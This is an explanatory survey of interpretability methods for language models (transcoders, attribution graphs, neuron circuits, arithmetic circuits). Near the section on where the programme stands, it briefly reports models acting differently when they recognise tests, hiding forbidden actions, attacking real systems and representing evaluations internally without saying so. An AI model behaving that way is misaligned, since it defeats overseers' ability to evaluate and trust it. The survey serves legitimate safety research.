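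Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the same problem with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that this feature activates a second feature after the feed-forward layer. But English surnames might also activate the second feature, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other prompts. Averaging over many prompts would give a general answer, but it would not explain what happens on any particular prompt.

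### Transcoders

Their solution is the **transcoder**, a wider and sparser layer that learns to imitate the original one:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that the feed-forward layer reads, and the entries of z are the feature activations. Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ (a row of W_enc), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector dᵢ (a column of W_dec), which it writes to the residual stream. Training minimises

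L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The equations are almost the same as for a sparse autoencoder, except that the target is the layer's output.

Once transcoders have replaced the layers, the effect of one feature on a later one is simple arithmetic. Feature i adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. At the same token, feature i therefore contributes

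zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to feature j's input. The activation zᵢ depends on the text, but dᵢ · eⱼ is a fixed weight that holds for every text. If the weight is 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 and an activation of 0 contributes nothing.

Researchers can also take the dot product of eⱼ with every token's embedding to rank the vocabulary by how strongly each token directly activates the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish surnames.

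To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features and tried to work out what they detect without reading the text that activated them. One feature in the ninth layer had connections leading back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it detects semicolons in citations that list several works, then confirmed this by reading the passages that activated it most. The guess could easily have been wrong, so this is better evidence than a label written after reading the passages, although the team did only a few such studies.

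Changing the training target didn't seem to make features harder to understand. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from Pythia 410M, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features had a clear pattern. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as autoencoders with similar sparsity. However, the team had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for both.

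### One transcoder for all the layers

Giving each layer its own transcoder can produce long, repetitive chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which mostly amplified the same signal. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with a **cross-layer transcoder**. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

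a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} · a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} · a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} · a_ℓ

E_ℓ contains the encoder vectors for layer ℓ, and D_{1→ℓ} contains the vectors that layer 1's features write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The training loss adds up the squared errors ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² over all layers, where y_ℓ is the original layer's output, plus a sparsity penalty:

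λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ), summed over all features i

‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all of feature i's output vectors, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, making a strong feature stronger barely increases the penalty. This should reduce the tendency of a simple penalty to make activations too small.

The team trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's small commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model averaged 88 active features per token, and the largest for Haiku averaged 235.

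Swapping all of a model's feed-forward layers for the transcoder gives a **replacement model**. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easier tokens. But small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them, and a replacement whose predictions differ so often can't be used to explain the original's.

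### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an **error term**, the exact difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's. They also copy the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators from the original model's run and hold them fixed.

The error terms guarantee that the repaired model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so this agreement is not evidence that the two work the same way. The team compares the repaired model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

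With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. A feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. An **attribution graph** displays these contributions as edges between four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from node s to node t has the value

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

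where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between them, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. For example, if a feature receives 3 from another feature, 1.5 from a token's embedding and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 4.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If feature X supplies half of the output's input and feature Y supplies 40% of X's, then Y has an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through X. With A now standing for the matrix of scaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

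B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Removing the nodes and edges with little influence typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, while the share of behaviour the graph explains falls by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released a library for building such graphs, described in *Circuit-Tracer*.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

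Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". It could do this by first identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group together activated features that promote "Austin". The other route ran directly from the Dallas features to the answer.

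To check this against the original model, the team pushed one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals. The model answered with other state capitals.
- Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas features almost unchanged.
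- Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

To test the middle step more directly, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found the corresponding features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. The swap doesn't show how much of the usual answer comes from this route and how much from the memorised link. Changes in other features are weaker evidence than changes in the answer, because the intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues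 therefore rely mainly on the model's output.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is the error terms, which affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. The graphs also leave out features that stay off, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The team found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about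 an invented "Michael Batkin".

Because attention is frozen, the graph also omits why the model attends to particular tokens. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". Finding that earlier token is the main thing an induction head does, but the graph doesn't show how it happens. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but not to the date 1945.

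Researchers have since begun to fill this gap. In November 2025, Anthropic studied 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku always answered correctly. When the user stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option, and suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) warn in *HeadVis* that an attention head rarely does the same thing on a narrow task as on text in general.

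### From one prompt to general rules

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Researchers hoped the fixed weights between features would provide more general explanations, and they sometimes do. By considering only features active on addition problems, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5.

Outside such narrow domains, the weights are hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream's limited number of dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and two features that never activate together can still have a large weight between them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows this in a one-layer transformer, where the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

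The researchers measured each weight's importance by estimating the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without it. Removing the least important 70% of weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Even after pruning, the helpful weights outnumbered the original model's parameters, so a complete description in these terms would still be very large.

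A filter that needs less computation multiplies the fixed weight between features i and j by a measure of how strongly they activate together, E[aᵢaⱼ]/E[aⱼ], where E is the average over many texts. In May 2026, Anthropic used it to study which of several similar features affects the model's behaviour. When a Claude model was asked for the colour of grass, two of its active features responded to green and promoted words related to green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature's strongest connections were to features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

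The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
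| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Using connections helped, but the best score was still far from zero. The test was also small, with only ten groups, and the team had deliberately made it difficult by choosing features that looked alike.

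### Does the substitute compute the answer in the same way?

A transcoder could reproduce a layer's outputs by a different method than the layer itself uses. This is a particular concern for cross-layer transcoders because their features skip layers. On the Copenhagen prompt, the single-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph has no such loop, so if the original model has one, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the model's steps.

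Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by making the same changes in the original model and the repaired replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. For pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model.

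Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such tests on ordinary text are not enough. They reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, replacing one word with a synonym changed about five of the 20 on average, and rephrasing the whole sentence changed about half. In one example, rewording replaced features about growing a pathogen with features about workplace culture, which could mislead someone using features to screen requests.

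Different features don't prove that the substitute is unfaithful, because the original model may also process the two wordings differently. Its own next-token prediction changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness directly. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to a layer if, for every input in a chosen region,

|MLP(x) − TC(x)| ≤ δ in every coordinate

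The region contains the vectors produced by all the paraphrases and every mixture of those vectors. A search for bad inputs gives a lower limit on the smallest possible δ, and a proof gives an upper limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, to a level that Ladner and Althoff consider too high for meaningful interpretation. This standard is strict, since some of the mixtures may not correspond to any real sentence. They checked one layer at a time and did not test attribution graphs, whose error terms remove the discrepancy on the prompt being studied.

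Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder to limit its worst-case error lowered the proven upper limit on that error by about 90%. Yet only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 when the wording changed.

### Where the programme stands

The two companies that did much of this work no longer treat complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's move towards problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI, with measurable tests of progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in tests for misalignment, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it from the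 model's activations. This seemed to stop the model from treating the situation as a test, without any circuit analysis.

Nanda still values curiosity-driven research but wants it to face an objective test early, ideally within two weeks.

Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the models' text may miss misbehaviour. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

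Some newer tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a residual stream vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions cover what the residual stream contains at one point, but they don't show how the feed-forward layers computed it. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

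## Do learned features do better than raw neurons?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders never reproduce a model exactly, whereas neurons are parts of the model itself and need no error terms. Most researchers still built circuits from learned features because they expected circuits of neurons to be far too large to read. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

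### How small can a neuron circuit be?

After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence patterns, the team used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, to rank every unit by its attribution. They kept the top-ranked units as the circuit, set all others to their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If m is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

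(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from a model with every unit set to its average. For example, if these are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is 0.9. The team also ran the reverse test. Ablating only the circuit should bring the same score close to zero.

Two changes made the neuron circuits small. One was to use hidden activations, which have a privileged basis, instead of coordinates of the layer's output. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, but still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features.

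The other change was a better attribution method. Earlier work used integrated gradients, averaging gradients along a path from the unit's activation on the paired sentence to its actual activation. This took ten backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching, or **RelP**, which takes one backward pass.

### How RelP works

A gradient can mislead when it passes through many nonlinearities, because the slope of each may change quickly. RelP takes the gradient through a simplified copy of the model, with some quantities frozen at their values on the current prompt:

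| Operation | Formula | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε) | freezes the denominator |
| Swish | z · sigmoid(z) | freezes sigmoid(z) |
| Attention | Σ Aₖvₖ | freezes the attention weights Aₖ |
| Gated product | Swish(g) × u | halves the gradient |

A neuron's score is then (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v, where v is its activation on the prompt and v′ is its activation on the paired sentence. On that prompt, the simplified copy gives the same output as the original, and only its gradients differ. Attribution graphs freeze attention and normalisation in the same way.

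The halving is necessary because a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If g = 2 and u = 3, the frozen sigmoid is about 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. Multiplying the input by the gradient assigns 5.3 each to the routes through the gate weights and the up weights, which adds up to twice the activation. Without the halving, a path's score would double at every gated layer it crossed.

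*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared the method's estimates with the effects of actually swapping activations between prompts. In eight models, the estimates generally matched these effects better than ordinary gradients did, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of feed-forward layers.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both agreement tests, counting a neuron once for each token where it appears. This closed the gap with autoencoder features, even though the comparison somewhat favored the autoencoders, whose circuits could include the error term as a node. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were also competitive in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

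Only a few neurons matter for a task when its circuit is small, but each of them may still have several meanings. For example, one neuron in the agreement circuits is positive at the end of English phrases joined by "and" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The connections are also far from sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

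### Dallas again, in neurons

The team then repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that appeared in the circuits for every task, which left 257. They picked 23 of these with relevant automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those found in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

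Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

This is good evidence that the intermediate steps can be found without training a dictionary. It is weaker than the original in one respect, because the team didn't repeat the experiment of swapping Texas for California, which had produced "Sacramento". They also chose the 23 neurons by hand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group and describe neurons.

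Their study of addition shows why descriptions matter. They used 10,000 sums to look for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random sum with that digit gets a higher score than a random sum without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron reached 0.9 or higher. As a check, they also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should be of little use in decimal addition, and found none. One neuron reached 0.99 for answers ending in 7, but its automatic description is about years in texts on US presidents or historical timelines.

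### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that graphs built from neurons and graphs built from transcoders often contain matching parts. They call a transcoder feature a **neuron feature** if two cosine similarities, both with the same neuron, exceed a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7:

- the similarity between the feature's encoder and the neuron's input direction, which is the sum or the difference of its up and gate weights, depending on the sign of the activation
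- the similarity between the feature's decoder and the neuron's output vector, with the matching sign

The threshold is strict, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries, but they are active more than ten times as often as other features. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of feature activations. The table gives results at the 0.7 threshold for six of the 13 publicly available transcoders that the researchers examined.

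| Model | Share of dictionary, later half of layers | Share of active features, earlier half | Share of active features, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4% | 26% | 14% |

In 11 of the 13 (all but Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 1.7B), neuron features made up a larger share of the active features in the later half of the model than in the earlier half. This fits the earlier evidence from sparse probing that early layers use more superposition, which would leave a transcoder fewer clean neurons to copy there.

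A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as the matching neuron, even when only the 32 most active neurons per token counted as active. The share of the layer's neurons with a matching decoder rose from 78% in a dictionary of 32,000 features to 93% in one of 256,000, and didn't rise further in wider dictionaries.

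### Do the other features belong to the model?

If a feature reflects something in the model, a transcoder trained from different random weights should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of top-k transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Increasing the number of features to a million only roughly doubled the number with a match, to about 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features.

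The result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU, which most of the 13 public transcoders use, a dictionary of 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features and 13,000 neuron features. So at least 54,000 features recurred without copying a neuron, and the researchers cannot explain why. This is a serious exception to their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer.

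Their other main test compares **Jacobians**. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how fast each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. At the input (1, 0.5), the three-neuron layer from the first section computes (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 1 − x₂), so its Jacobian has the rows (1, 1) and (0, −1). Each active neuron's contribution to this table is the product of each entry of its output vector with each entry of its input weights. Neuron A contributes the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and neuron C contributes (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding these contributions gives the full Jacobian.

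Transcoder features contribute to the transcoder's Jacobian in the same way. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the original layer's. Neuron features alone did just as well, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. In the later layers, pruned neurons matched or beat the whole transcoder. The non-neuron features therefore capture little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input. They could still predict the effects of larger changes, which this test doesn't cover.

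A case study of addition gives a less clear answer. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and zeroing them cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In one public transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same small set of output directions. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely match neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as products of incomplete training. But removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by about 45 points more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 seem to carry information that matters once the 63 are gone.

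### Which tasks favour which unit?

The same study compared neurons and transcoders directly. It pruned the neurons, counting only the most active ones for each token, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

| Task | Better unit |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions (KL divergence) | Neurons, after a trained correction |
| Rebuilding the layer's output | Transcoder features |
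| Detecting a known concept with one unit | Neurons |
| Grouping texts by meaning, strongest activations | About equal |
| Grouping texts by meaning, all strengths | Transcoder features |
| Representing specific two-word phrases | Transcoder features |

**Predictions and reconstruction.** Pruning the neurons of Gemma 3 4B without correcting the output badly damaged the model's predictions. The error in the layers' outputs was larger than their variance, so replacing the outputs with their mean would have been more accurate. The researchers then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a much higher reconstruction error.

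The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use every part of an output equally. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 4, 10) and later layers don't use the last coordinate. A substitute that outputs (3, 4, 0) has a squared error of 100 but leaves the predictions unchanged. One that outputs (3, 2, 10) has a squared error of only 4 but may change them. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

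However, the comparison favours neurons because the training loss for the linear maps included the KL divergence itself, while the public transcoders received no similar training. Giving both the same extra training would be a fairer test.

On the 113 classification datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test autoencoders, the best single neuron beat the best single transcoder feature in all eight models. The average advantage ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 AUC across models.

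Transcoders did better at detecting two-word phrases such as "social security". The researchers tested 1,500 phrases, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In Gemma 3 4B, groups of eight neurons could tell the examples apart almost perfectly. But the researchers also took the best single unit for each phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The gap was smaller in Qwen 3 4B, at 21.7% compared with 0.6%.

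So a probe can detect a phrase from neurons even though no neuron is specific to it. The neurons' better results on the 113 datasets are also weaker evidence for them, because the best-scoring neuron may respond mainly to something that accompanies the concept. The gap on phrases may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models because they have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 20.1% of the selected expert neurons passed the same check.

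**Sorting tests.** To measure how consistent a unit's meaning is, the researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the test used only passages with the strongest activations. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores. The toy model of computation in superposition would predict this drop.

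In attribution graphs, whether learned features do better than neurons depends on the transcoder. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders explained more of the output than neuron graphs did, but graphs from top-k transcoders did not. Neuron graphs can still identify useful targets for intervention. Researchers used one to find 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B related to apology and distress. When they multiplied these neurons' output vectors by −4, the share of frustrating conversations in which the model seemed clearly distressed fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two general benchmarks didn't change.

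### Neurons on the autoencoder benchmark

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had already scored neurons on SAEBench, the set of tests designed for autoencoders. They used either all of a layer's neurons or only the ten most active for each token. The scores for neurons and autoencoders fell in a similar range on all eight metrics. The results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B include two of these:

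| Units | Absorption (lower is better) | Sparse probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder features | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| Randomly initialised model | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The model in the last row has learned nothing, yet it gets almost the best possible absorption score, so a low score isn't evidence that a unit captures a concept well. This model also beats the ten most active neurons at sparse probing. Neurons and autoencoders may therefore score similarly largely because the tests are so easy that poor units also do well. Ten neurons per token may also be too few, since they explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend around 64.

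Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features have no similar neuron, and suggested that transcoders may learn features that the original layer lacks. This is consistent with neuron features accounting for about half of all activations in many later layers, because Ye and colleagues counted each feature once, however rarely it was active.

### Features made from several neurons

A feature without a matching neuron could also be a real combination of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski prompted Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three active neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "ted". One of their transcoders had a feature whose strongest examples all contained "red". Its decoder had a similarity of 0.73 with the red-and-transparent neuron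 and 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons. This transcoder seems to have separated out one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, as dictionary learning is supposed to do.

Shafran and colleagues look for such combinations directly. They record a layer's hidden activations on n tokens as a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a weighted group of neurons. Y gives the strength of each feature on each token and has no negative entries, so features can only be added together, not subtracted. The method, **semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation**, alternates between improving Z and improving Y, and keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z so that the groups stay small.

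The three-neuron layer shows how it works. On the inputs (1, 0.5), (2, 0) and (0, 1), its hidden vectors are (1, 0, 0.5), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Two features are enough to rebuild them exactly:

- (1, 0, 0.5), which combines neurons A and C and has strengths 1, 2 and 0 on the three inputs
- (0, 1, 0), which is neuron B alone and has strengths 0, 0 and 1

Multiplying a feature by the down projection gives the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. For the combination of A and C, this vector is (0.5, 0.5).

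The researchers applied the method to GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most layers, over three-quarters of the factorised features responded more to new sentences that fitted their descriptions than to neutral ones, a result about as good as that of public autoencoders. The researchers also tested steering by amplifying one feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the feature's concept. The factorised features beat the autoencoders on this test in every layer tested, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples.

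The steering result may depend on scale. The experiment used only 100 factorised features per layer, which probably cover broader concepts than features drawn at random from an autoencoder with tens of thousands. Autoencoders trained with the same number of features on the same text did worse, but the researchers say that more tuning could have improved them. They didn't test the method with more than 400 features.

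The neuron groups also show that one neuron can contribute to several related features. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all the days of the week raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5, raised that of "Wednesday" slightly, and lowered those of the other five days. A description of one shared neuron could correctly mention days of the week, but only the whole group determines which day the model favours.

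## Which groups of neurons carry out recognisable computations?

Arithmetic gives some of the clearest examples of neurons computing something together, because researchers can test every pair of numbers and know each answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

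### Separate rules of thumb

When Llama 3 8B solves an arithmetic problem, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final token, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. For each of the four arithmetic operations, leaving about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) unchanged and fixing the others in these layers at their average activations preserved most of the model's performance.

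The team then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes numbers in that range. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when it is even. These neurons often write information for later layers instead of promoting an answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

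The prompt "226 − 68 =" fits several patterns, and each matching neuron slightly raises the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Removing neurons for several of the patterns a prompt fit lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for patterns it didn't fit.

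The team drew up the list of patterns by looking at the plots, so it contains only patterns that people recognise. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be a separate rule of thumb or one part of a more systematic method.

### Adding on circles

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a method in Llama 3.1 8B. The model represents a number by its position on several circles, each with its own period. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at n/T of a full turn, so numbers that differ by T share a position. With period 10, for example, 8 and 18 both sit at 288°. These periodic signals, known as Fourier features, have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 arithmetic.

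To add two numbers on a circle, the model has to add their angles, α and β. The position of the sum depends only on products of sines and cosines:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

With period 2, every even number has a cosine of 1, every odd number has a cosine of −1, and all the sines are zero, so the cosine for a sum is the product of the two numbers' cosines. For 18 + 4, the product is 1 × 1 = 1, so the sum is even. For 18 + 5, it is 1 × −1 = −1, so the sum is odd. With period 10, 18 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. The formulas give their sum a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of 0.95, which put it at 72°, the position shared by all numbers ending in 2.

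A gated neuron is well suited to this because it multiplies two quantities. The 28 addition neurons from the transcoder comparison, 0.2% of layer 18, write to these circles. On questions about times and dates, about 17 of them read one number mainly through their gate weights and the other mainly through their up weights. For example, one neuron's gate responds to hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, while its up weights respond to "in six hours" and "in eleven hours". The neurons compute the sum jointly. Each adds a vector to its circle, and the vectors from all the neurons with the same period together point to the answer. In plain addition, both sets of weights respond to both numbers, so the formulas above are at best a simplified account of what the neurons do.

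Small periods help separate neighbouring answers. On the circle with period 100, 22 and 23 are less than 4° apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. When the team zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. The team tested this by copying the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100.

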